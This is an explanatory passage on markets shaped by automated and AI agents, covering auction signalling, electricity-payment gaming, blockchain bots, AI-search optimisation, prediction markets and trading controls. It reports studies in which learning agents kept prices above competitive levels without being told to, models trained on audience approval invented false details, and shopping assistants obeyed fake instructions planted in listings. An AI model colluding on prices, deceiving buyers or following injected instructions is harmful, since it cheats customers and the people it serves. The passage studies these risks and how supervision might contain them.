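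Bidders used that freedom to send each other messages in the digits of their bids. Two phone companies, US West and McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. Most bids were in round thousands, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod understood the threat and stopped bidding for Rochester. It then outbid US West in Iowa, so US West didn't have to pay for either licence there.

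Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz later studied the whole auction, which raised about $2.5 billion. Only a few bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, but those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it than others did. Nobody knows exactly how much the government lost, because the prices without signalling can only be guessed.

The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a short list of amounts, which removed the spare digits. In some later auctions it also hid bidders' identities until the end, which made it harder to threaten a particular bidder.

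Bidders can still signal to each other through their bids when they have to choose amounts from a menu. In a German spectrum auction in 1999, each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 20 million marks per megahertz for half of the blocks and 18.18 million for the other half. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20, so its rival T-Mobile took this as an offer to split the blocks at 20 million each, and the auction ended after two rounds.

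Large spectrum auctions are too rare for an agent to learn such tricks by trial and error in live sales. It would have to practise in a simulator or start from what people have written, and language models' training data probably includes accounts of both of these cases. Auctions that run every day give an agent many more chances to learn from experience.

### Power plants that profited from running at a loss

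Electricity markets run daily auctions in which plant owners submit offers and the grid operator's software picks the cheapest combination of plants that will meet demand. Because starting a plant is expensive, California's grid operator made up the difference when a plant it had scheduled did not earn enough from sales to cover its costs. The rules let owners claim up to twice their actual costs of starting up and of running at minimum output.

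JPMorgan's energy trading unit controlled several old gas plants in California that were usually too expensive to run, but such plants could still make money. In a simplified example, a plant costs $50,000 to run for a day at minimum output, and the power sells for $30,000. An owner paid only the market price would leave it off. But if the owner offers extra output at a very low price, the market's software may schedule the plant. The owner then claims $100,000 in costs. Customers pay $30,000 for the power and another $70,000 as a top-up, and the owner makes a profit of $50,000.

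The grid operator changed the formulas for these payments through emergency filings in March and June 2011, but the traders switched to other strategies. The federal energy regulator identified 12 strategies, used in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012. In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, including a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

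An automated system could have searched for bidding strategies in this market because the payment rules were formulas, the offers went to software, and each day's payments showed whether a strategy had worked. A team of human traders kept finding new strategies for two years while the operator tried to stop them. A program could test far more combinations of offers, but the regulator's general ban on manipulation would also apply to its owner.

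In simulations reported in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), reinforcement-learning agents kept electricity prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, especially when power lines were full. A full line can't carry more power from distant plants, so the few nearby ones face less competition. The paper presents its results as a warning rather than as conclusive evidence.

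### Bots that bid for their place in a block

Bidding programs compete most openly on blockchains. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a record of transactions that many computers maintain, adding new ones in batches called blocks. Whoever assembles a block decides the order of its transactions, and that order can be worth money. As far as anyone can tell, most of the bots that compete over this order follow fixed rules rather than learn.

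Some of the profit comes from price gaps. If a token costs $100 on one blockchain exchange and $103 on another, the first bot to buy on one and sell on the other makes the profit. Other bots exploit customers. A customer might send an order to buy 1,000 tokens, expecting to pay $1.01 each but accepting up to $1.03. A bot that sees the waiting order buys first, which pushes the customer's price up to $1.03, and then sells immediately. The customer pays $20 more than expected, and the bot keeps that $20 minus its trading costs. Flashbots, a research company that also builds software for this market, counted more than $600 million of such profits on Ethereum between January 2020 and September 2022.

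At first the bots competed through transaction fees, because most block producers put the transactions with the highest fees first. Philip Daian and co-authors described these contests in 2019. Bots could see one another's waiting bids and kept raising their own until someone produced the next block. The losers' transactions often went into the block too, where they failed but still incurred fees and took up space that ordinary users wanted.

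In 2021, Flashbots moved the bidding into a separate auction, where bots sent sealed bids privately and losers paid nothing. A second redesign followed in September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it selects block producers. Specialised companies called builders now collect transactions and bots' bids, assemble whole blocks, and bid to have their block used. The many computers that maintain the record, called validators, take turns adding a block, and the one whose turn it is normally takes the highest bid. About nine in ten blocks have been made this way.

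This spared small validators from having to run sophisticated trading software, but it concentrated block building. Sen Yang and two co-authors reported in 2024 that two builders produced more than 85% of Ethereum's blocks. A builder with exclusive orders has a lasting advantage. If every builder can earn $100 from public transactions and one can earn another $60 from orders only it receives, that builder can win by bidding just over $100 and keep almost $60. Bots and trading apps prefer to send orders to the builder that wins most often, which strengthens its position. One of the two leading builders has since joined BuilderNet, a network meant to share orders more widely, but BuilderNet and its main rival, Titan, still built most blocks in 2025.

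Aldridge calls the result an institutionalised form of the front-running that frequent batch auctions were designed to remove. A builder also batches orders, but executes them one after another in the most profitable sequence instead of all at one price.

Selling speed openly has led to similar concentration. In April 2025 Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on Ethereum's behalf, began auctioning one-minute periods during which the winner can skip a short delay. A study of the first months found that two firms won more than 90% of the auctions. About 22% of the transactions sent through the fast lane failed, which suggests that bots were still flooding the network with speculative attempts. Arbitrum's auction income also fell as bidders competed less.

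## Competition between AI systems for attention, rankings and forecasts

Sellers can pay openly for a good place in an auction. They can also climb a ranking by raising their scores on whatever it measures, which is rarely exactly what users care about. A travel site can't measure how good a hotel is, so it uses proxies, which are measurable things that tend to go with a good hotel, such as reviews, clicks and a description that matches the search. When hotels compete on these proxies, some raise their scores without improving the hotel, and the ranking becomes less informative.

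### Paying to stay in the same place

Suppose three sellers share 1,000 visitors a week in proportion to their scores, and each visitor is worth $1. For $50 a week, a seller can have an AI system rewrite its listing, which raises its score by half:

| Seller | Score | Visitors if nobody rewrites | Visitors if only this seller rewrites | Visitors if only this seller doesn't | Visitors if all rewrite |
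|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 500 | 600 | 400 | 500 |
| B | 3 | 300 | 391 | 222 | 300 |
| C | 2 | 200 | 273 | 143 | 200 |

Rewriting brings each seller more than $50 of extra business whatever the other two do, so all three rewrite. Their order and visitor numbers stay the same, but each is $50 a week poorer.

The ranking is still accurate in this example because every seller raised its score by the same proportion. Users lose out when some sellers are better at raising scores, or less honest, than others. If C makes false claims that triple its score to 6 while the others rewrite honestly, it ranks above B, whose score is 4.5.

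In a simple model, a seller's score is its quality plus a boost from gaming the system, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between score and quality is then:

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_g²)

Here σ_q is how much quality varies between sellers, and σ_g is how much the boost varies. If everyone gets the same boost, σ_g is 0 and the correlation is 1. The correlation falls to 0.71 if the boost varies as much as quality does, and to 0.45 if it varies twice as much.

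### Rewriting text for AI search

Many people now ask a chatbot for a recommendation instead of reading a page of links, so sellers have begun to rewrite their text for language models. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in online shopping. They matched realistic requests with ten Amazon listings each, had a language model rewrite one of the ten without inventing facts, and checked whether five other models then ranked the products differently.

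When asked in one sentence to improve a product listing, GPT-5 raised it by an average of 0.56 places in the ranking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it by 0.57. The weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 0.36 places. Most of the fifteen hand-written sets of instructions did worse than the one-sentence request. Instructions that another model had repeatedly revised did much better than any of the hand-written ones. Revisions that started from different instructions ended up with a similar style, and that style worked on all five rankers. If most shoppers' assistants respond to the same style, sellers won't need to learn a different one for each assistant.

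These tests changed one listing at a time, so every place it gained was a place another product lost. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) let several sellers optimise at once and found that total gains shrank as more of them did so. It also found most current methods largely ineffective. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) reports that unchanged text loses visibility when competitors rewrite theirs, as in the example of the three sellers. A survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), warns that one seller's early gain may fall to zero once everyone adopts the same method.

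Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested whether the features of top-ranked documents become less informative about quality as competitors copy them. In each of 20 rounds, one language model ranked competing documents, a statistical program identified the features that the top tenth shared, and a second model rewrote about 29% of the others to be more like the top tenth. A third model judged quality. At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be slightly better. This link weakened in all six subject areas, and for general web pages the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10. When the second model rewrote documents towards random features instead, the link weakened much less or not at all.

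The documents mostly did not get worse, and the shopping pages improved. But the winning features, which were a weak sign of quality to begin with, became a weaker one. Real rankings might degrade less because search companies change their formulas, while the ranking model in this simulation stayed the same. But real sellers can invent facts, which the rewriters in the simulation were told not to do.

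### Moloch's Bargain

A model can learn from its audience's reactions to make false claims, even if the seller doesn't ask for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each text had to be based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. The model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who commented on both and chose one. They then trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

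Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for misleading content before and after training. The table gives the results of the second method, where a 50% win rate would mean no improvement:

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
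| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80. In another, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. The models made these claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

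The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 (1.7%) to 49 (4.8%). Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, election disinformation did not rise on average, but misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased.

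Competing for approval therefore often seems to make a model less truthful, and the size of the effect seems to depend on the audience. The gain in persuasiveness is better established, at least for sales, because real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56.2% of the time. The simulated audience couldn't look anything up, so inventing details carried no penalty. Real customers can return a case falsely described as silicone, but few readers would check a death toll.

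### Agents that buy from the first seller to reply

If AI agents also do the buying, sellers will compete for the agents' approval instead of people's. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study this. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave each customer an assistant agent and each restaurant or building contractor a service agent. An assistant could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. A customer's gain from a purchase was:

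gain = value × fit − price

The fit was 1 if the order included everything the customer wanted and 0 otherwise. A customer who values a meal with parking at $20 and pays $12 gains $8, but loses $12 if the restaurant has no parking.

When the search showed each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Longer lists reduced customers' total gains, which fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the search returned 100 results instead of three. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they were shown.

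The assistants also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and a 4.5-fold advantage in the least biased case. If the first restaurant asks $12 and the third would have asked $9, accepting the first offer costs the customer $3. The bias also gives restaurants a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food, much as stock exchanges give traders a reason to buy faster connections.

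The researchers gave some businesses descriptions containing fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or text disguised as instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to manipulate, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models are probably better at resisting these tricks, since the stronger models in the test already resisted most of them. The bias towards first offers is more worrying because the strong models had it too.

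### How a prediction market makes a forecast

A prediction market also ranks possibilities by price, but anyone who pushes a price the wrong way can lose money. If a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying it. Such purchases raise the price until traders no longer think it is too low, so the price combines their information, with more weight on traders who bet more.

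Some markets set prices by formula instead of an order book. Manifold, a forecasting site that mainly uses play money, keeps a reserve of "yes" and "no" shares. The price of a "yes" share is the number of "no" shares divided by the total, so a reserve of 100 of each gives a price of 50%. Suppose a trader spends 10 units on "yes". Manifold first adds 10 shares of each kind to the reserve, making 110 of each. It then gives the trader enough "yes" shares to bring the number of "yes" shares times the number of "no" shares back to 100 × 100. That leaves 90.9 "yes" shares in the reserve, so the trader gets 19.1. The new price is 110 / (110 + 90.9), or about 55%.

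### Bots in prediction markets

Trading on the two largest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, reached nearly $24 billion a month by April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user*. It then doubled between May and July, mostly because of sports (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*).

Much of this trading is automated. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino analysed every Polymarket account active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it traded, or made 1,000 in total. By this definition, bots were 5% of accounts but made 75% of trades by value, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg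 Finds*. Bots are even more dominant in contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise in the next five minutes. The data company Dune counted 56 million trades by bots in these markets and 166,000 by casual users.

Together the bots made $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts, and most of the bots lost money. Pew likewise found that among accounts with at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained more than $1,000. The top 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of the profits from betting on the November 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

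Ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the successful bots but paid too much for it. For example, someone who pays 95 cents for contracts with a 93% chance of paying out $1 is nearly always right but loses an average of 2 cents a contract. A bot that pays 50 cents for contracts with a 55% chance is wrong almost half the time but makes an average of 5 cents on each.

These figures don't show how many of the bots use modern AI. The definition depends only on how often an account trades, so it includes fixed-rule programs and people who trade very often, but would miss an LLM agent that trades twice a day. The bots' profits also don't show that bots make forecasts worse. A bot that corrects a stale price makes the forecast more accurate, although customers who keep losing may eventually leave, and the market would then lose their information.

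Some bots profit from information that insiders were not supposed to trade on. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found signs of possible insider trading, especially in markets on military action. Polymarket publishes every trade under a pseudonym, so fast traders can identify a likely insider and copy the bet. The price then reflects the insider's information sooner, which improves the forecast but may endanger the soldiers involved.

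### Can someone buy a forecast?

A political campaign might want the price in a prediction market to overstate its candidate's chance of winning. Suppose the true chance is 40% and the campaign wants to keep the price at 50 cents. Each contract pays $1 if the candidate wins, so it is worth 40 cents on average. If well-informed traders sell the campaign 100,000 contracts at 50 cents, it can expect to lose $10,000 to them. The price stays too high only while the campaign keeps buying, and the profit attracts other well-informed traders. The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a market more accurate in this way.

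This argument assumes that other traders know the price is wrong. If they take it as a sign that somebody has learned something, they may raise their own estimates instead of selling. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets. They chose markets at random to push up by 5 percentage points, push down by 5 or leave alone, and then compared average prices in the first two groups:

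| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Each bet cost at most about $2 at Manifold's exchange rate for charity donations. More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Markets recovered faster if they had more traders, more activity or a forecast of the same event published elsewhere. A follow-up experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

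The markets in the main experiment had only 27 traders on average, and the researchers left out any that would have been expensive to move. A push of 5 points is also small enough that traders could mistake it for a reaction to news. The results are therefore good evidence that a little money can distort a small market for weeks, but weaker evidence about a presidential election market with billions of dollars at stake. In a 1998 study of horse racing, the effect of fake bets, which the researcher later cancelled, disappeared within about 20 minutes.

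A manipulator can also try to change the outcome. A trader who has bet that Bitcoin will rise over five minutes could buy Bitcoin just before the contract ends. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies such contracts on Polymarket, where trading had reached $30–40 million a day by March 2026. Better-informed traders can't correct the forecast if the manipulator has made it come true.

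### Machines that trade on false news

Financial markets also rely on outside signals, and the fastest traders have little time to check them. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% within minutes, and the S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the report. Many observers blamed programs that scan headlines, because few people could have read the message and sold so fast. However, public price data do not show who was selling.

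Trading on an unconfirmed report can be sensible for an individual firm. Suppose a headline would lower share prices by 3% if true. A program that sells at once makes 3% if the headline is true and loses perhaps 0.5% in trading costs and poor prices if it is false. Selling is profitable on average if the headline has more than about a 14% chance of being true (0.5/3.5). A program that waits ten seconds for confirmation may find that its rivals have already taken the profit. Competition on speed therefore rewards trading on reports that are probably false. The first sales can then set off stop-loss orders and other automatic selling.

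There have been several similar cases since:

- In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter through accounts with paid verification badges. US shares dipped by a few tenths of a percent and soon recovered.
- In January 2024, someone took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and announced that it had approved Bitcoin funds. Bitcoin jumped and then fell. The commission really did approve the funds the next day.
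- In April 2025, a false report that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs added more than $2 trillion to US share prices within minutes, before a denial reversed the gain. Two days later the president announced a 90-day pause.

People and programs both traded in these episodes, and nobody outside the firms can tell their trades apart. The last two cases also show why a program can't just ignore surprising claims, since both false reports came true within days.

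Language models could make this problem better or worse. A model can judge whether a report is plausible and look for a second source, which a simple keyword scanner can't do, but this takes seconds, and a fast trader may not want to wait. Models also make it easy to produce many versions of a false story, so the second source may be fake too.

### Keeping signals trustworthy

Fake reviews and listings do more damage once people stop believing real ones. If shoppers can't tell real reviews from invented ones, an honest new seller can't prove that its product is good, and shoppers fall back on brands they already know. In Karten and colleagues' simulated used-car market, buyers placed fewer bids overall as one owner ran more fake sellers, because they passed over more listings that looked suspicious.

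**Identity checks** make fake accounts more expensive. Suppose a false name earns a fraudster $2,000 before buyers stop trusting it. If new names are free, the fraudster can keep repeating the fraud. A $500 deposit that the fraudster forfeits when caught still leaves a profit of $1,500, while a $3,000 deposit makes the fraud unprofitable. But a deposit that large would also keep out many honest newcomers. Identity checks would not have stopped the false reports of 2013 and January 2024, because both came from hijacked genuine accounts.

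**Reputation systems** work only if buyers use them and new seller names don't start with too much trust. In Karten and colleagues' market, a new name began with a rating of 0.8 out of 1, and the fraudster replaced any name whose rating fell below 0.3. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and the fraudster's names averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but ordinary buying agents made little systematic use of the difference. Starting new names at a lower rating would help buyers avoid the fraudster but make it harder for honest sellers to find their first customers.

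**Defensive agents** check claims on the user's behalf. Bagga and colleagues told their ranking models to flag products with misleading or manipulative descriptions. This penalized open manipulation, and rewriters trained against these rankers tended towards ordinary, non-manipulative text. Such flags can catch a suspicious style more easily than a plausible lie, like the silicone watch case. An agent can detect that kind of lie only by comparing the claim with a source that the seller doesn't control.

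The bias towards first offers may be easier to fix. An assistant could collect offers for a minute and compare them all at once, as a frequent batch auction does with orders. A restaurant would then gain nothing by replying a second faster, and few customers would mind the wait.

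## Trading halts, order checks and supervision at machine speed

A shopping assistant can wait a minute before accepting an offer, but a trading program that waits may lose the trade. Markets therefore rely on outside controls to slow or stop fast programs. Most of these controls were responses to crashes that involved people or fixed-rule programs. They work fairly well when one program goes wrong, but much less well when many programs together cause harm while each stays within its own limits.

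### Six layers of control

| Control | Trigger | Reaction time | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm testing | A new or materially changed program | Before the program trades | Faults that appear in conditions somebody thought to simulate |
| Pre-trade limits | An order that is too large, badly priced or beyond a credit limit | Microseconds | Typing errors and runaway programs |
| Price band on one share | A trade too far from the recent average price | Immediate, with a pause after 15 seconds | A sudden gap in one order book |
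| Market-wide circuit breaker | A large fall in a share index | Almost immediate | General panic |
| Kill switch | Staff or software notice a program out of control | Seconds to many minutes | Faults that got past the earlier checks |
| Surveillance | A suspicious pattern in trading records | A day to several years | Manipulation |

### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms to test trading algorithms before using them and again after any material change. The firms' systems must also be able to handle twice the peak traffic of the previous six months.

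In the United States, the market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to check every order they send to an exchange, including orders from customers who connect directly. The broker's software has to reject orders that would take a customer past a credit limit, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier orders.

EU firms must run similar checks. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), from the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, distinguishes two kinds. Firms must have hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader cannot override. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which show a warning that the trader can dismiss.

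An accident at Citigroup in London shows the difference. On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up listing 711 warnings, most of them visible only by scrolling, and the other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in small pieces. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices briefly plunged. ESMA's briefing came from a review that followed this crash.

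Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had a worse accident on 1 August 2012, when the market access rule was already in force. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a program that nobody had used for years. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old program, so customers' orders carrying that signal started the old program on the eighth server.

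The old program split large orders into small ones. It was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the full amount, but engineers had moved the code that kept count, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

A working pre-trade limit would have stopped Knight's unwanted orders almost at once. The account that collected the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders, and the account ended up with positions of nearly $7 billion. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

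ESMA now expects firms to check each small order separately and also to check the running total of small orders against the original large one, a check that Knight's old program had lost.

### Price bands on single shares

Exchanges have their own controls for orders that pass the broker's checks. After the 2010 Flash Crash, US regulators approved price bands that apply on every US stock exchange, so that traders can't avoid a pause by sending their orders to another exchange.

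For most large companies, the band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the last five minutes. Suppose that average is $100, so the band is $95 to $105, and a faulty program sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares:

| Offers to buy | Sale without a band | Sale with a band |
|---|---|---|
| 300 shares at $99 | $29,700 | $29,700 |
| 400 shares at $96 | $38,400 | $38,400 |
| 300 shares at $80 | $24,000 | None |

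With the band, the exchange offers the last 300 shares at $95 instead of selling them at $80. If buyers take them within 15 seconds, trading continues and the seller receives $28,500. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses on all exchanges for at least five minutes and restarts with a single auction, which collects orders much as a frequent batch auction does.

The five-minute pause gives people time to notice that the price is wrong. It should also help LLM agents, since an agent that needs 30 seconds to decide would miss the 15-second window but could place an order during the pause.

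Price bands don't stop slow falls, because the average they are set around moves down with the price. A share that loses 0.5% a minute stays well inside a 5% band but is down 26% after an hour. This is partly deliberate, since the bands exist to stop sudden gaps, not to set a company's value.

On 24 August 2015, the price bands added to the disruption. Worries about China's economy had caused heavy selling before US markets opened, and many shares started trading late or at very low prices. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 shares and funds, most of them exchange-traded funds.

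When a fund's price falls below the value of the shares it owns, traders normally buy the fund and sell those shares, which closes the gap. They could not do this safely when trading in some of the shares was paused or had not opened. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, although the index was down only about 5%. Some pauses delayed the recovery, because a price that had started far too low hit the top of its band as it rose.

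Each pause had followed the rules, but the people who designed the price bands had thought mainly about one share at a time. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts, so that a pause lasts longer when buyers and sellers are still far apart on price.

### Halting the whole market

The US market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% level applies.

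A 7% fall in the index halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The index did not fall as far as 13% on any of those days. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

China's trading-halt rule failed within a week. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index triggered both halts. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 13 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

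An approaching halt can speed up selling because nobody wants to be locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs cash today. If the market stays open, waiting will bring a price 1% better on average. If it closes, the investor will have to borrow at short notice, which costs the equivalent of 4%. With a chance q that the market closes, selling now is better when:

4q > 1 × (1 − q), or q > 20%

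As the index nears the limit, q rises above 20% and the investor sells. Other investors in the same position sell too, which pushes the index closer to the limit and raises q again.

China's levels made this worse. They were only 2 percentage points apart, so after the first halt everyone knew the market might soon close for the day. Falls of 5% were also fairly common in China at the time. The US levels are further apart, and the working group found no strong magnet effect in March 2020, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on where the limits are set.

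Learning agents could strengthen the effect. Market-wide halts are rare in live trading, but a reinforcement learner could train on many of them in a simulator and learn to sell just before they happen. An LLM agent could read the rule and work out the same tactic. A halt also helps only if it gives buyers time to arrive. If most agents use the same model, a 15-minute pause may instead give them time to reach the same pessimistic conclusion.

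### A crash without common halts

Crypto markets have no shared circuit breaker. On Friday 10 October 2025, after US stock exchanges had closed for the weekend, President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Over the next day, crypto exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money. Bitcoin fell by more than 10%, and some smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes.

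A trader who puts up $10 to hold $100 of Bitcoin has nothing left after a 10% fall, so the exchange's software sells the position before the price falls that far. Each forced sale lowers the price and can trigger another. Some exchanges also ran short of money to cover losses, so they closed other customers' profitable positions. This exposed traders who had been using those positions to offset losses on other exchanges.

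Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own price to value the USDe that customers had posted as collateral, so it liquidated the positions of some customers whose tokens were still worth nearly a dollar each on other exchanges. It later paid about $283 million in compensation.

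A simultaneous halt across exchanges would have given customers time to add money and market makers time to compare prices. But exchanges in many countries would have had to agree on it, and some crypto exchanges are programs that no single company can pause. If only one exchange had stopped, traders might have sold more heavily on the others. As far as anyone outside the exchanges can tell, the forced selling came from fixed rules, so the crash shows what happens without halts but not how learning agents behave.

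### Kill switches and later surveillance

A kill switch cancels a program's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. EU firms must have one that covers every venue they trade on. Their monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and risk staff who don't answer to the trader must also watch the alerts.

Deciding what to do then is often the slow part. At Knight, staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. They guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

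Stopping a program also has drawbacks, so a manager who isn't sure something is wrong has a reason to wait. The firm is left holding whatever the program has already bought, and if the program is a market maker, its standing offers disappear from the order book.

Surveillance comes last and looks for manipulation such as spoofing. EU firms' own systems must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, unless staff have to do part of the work by hand. Investigations take far longer. US authorities charged Navinder Sarao over spoofing almost five years after the Flash Crash. Prosecution that slow may still deter people who fear prison, but a program that has learned to spoof could do it millions of times before anyone finds it.

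### What learning agents change

**Behaviour can shift after testing.** Suppose a firm retrains its trading program every week, and the program's typical order grows by 3% each time. Each change looks minor, but after 20 weeks the typical order is 81% larger than in the version the firm tested. ESMA warns firms about these accumulated changes and treats retraining as a good reason to test again, but it does not say how much change is too much. A program that learns continuously never has a finished version to test, so a firm may have to freeze it during trading and retest it after each round of learning.

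*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, warns that later training can weaken the limits built into a model. It proposes that firms record each version of a model, each retraining, each change to its goal and each time a person intervened.

An LLM agent's behavior may change when its supplier updates the model. ESMA holds the trading firm fully responsible for software it buys or rents, and expects the firm to be able to suspend that software without the supplier's consent. A firm can switch off a rented model fairly easily, but showing that it understands the model will be much harder.

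**Orders that are acceptable individually can cause harm together.** ESMA's running-total check works within one firm, but nobody applies it across firms. If 200 firms each have a $10 million limit and each firm's agent sells $5 million in the same minute, the market must absorb $1 billion of selling even though every order passed every check. The shared risk rules in Kohli's simulation caused harm in this way.

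The AFM therefore wants supervisors to look beyond single algorithms to how models interact, and wants firms to test for those interactions. A firm can test how its own program reacts to a falling market, but it can't easily test what happens when its rivals' programs react too, because it doesn't have those programs.

**Trading can spread across venues and countries.** An agent might push down a share's price in Amsterdam while holding a contract in London that gains from the fall. The Amsterdam exchange would see some unprofitable selling, and the London venue would see an ordinary profit. Only someone with both sets of records could connect the selling to the profit. The AFM notes that adaptive programs might also vary their timing or spread their orders in ways that hide a pattern, even if nobody told them to.

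The AFM also considers a scenario it calls hypothetical, in which AI agents trade directly with one another outside recognised exchanges or create new agents. It says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread. It suggests that every agent able to place an order should have a named person or company answerable for it, and that the same rules should apply to any agent it creates. The next section covers who is liable when such an agent breaks the law.

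### Human approval and a market-wide kill switch

Requiring a person to approve every trade suits a small investor who trades twice a week. But if a program sends 10,000 orders a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, checking them all would take 83 hours. The person would approve most of them without reading them, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed the warnings. ESMA still counts an order as algorithmic trading if an algorithm chose its price, quantity or timing, even if a person approved it.

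In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor said that the rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a human approve everything they do was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). Breeden also raised the idea of market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

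Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. However, Breeden presented market-wide kill switches only as something to explore in simulations, and did not propose a rule.

Such a switch could stop all trading or only the agents that use a faulty model. If it stopped all trading, it would differ from today's circuit breakers mainly in its trigger, which might be evidence of a faulty model instead of a fall in prices. Stopping only the affected agents would be more precise, but the authorities would need to know which firms use which model, and at present nobody outside the firms reliably knows this.

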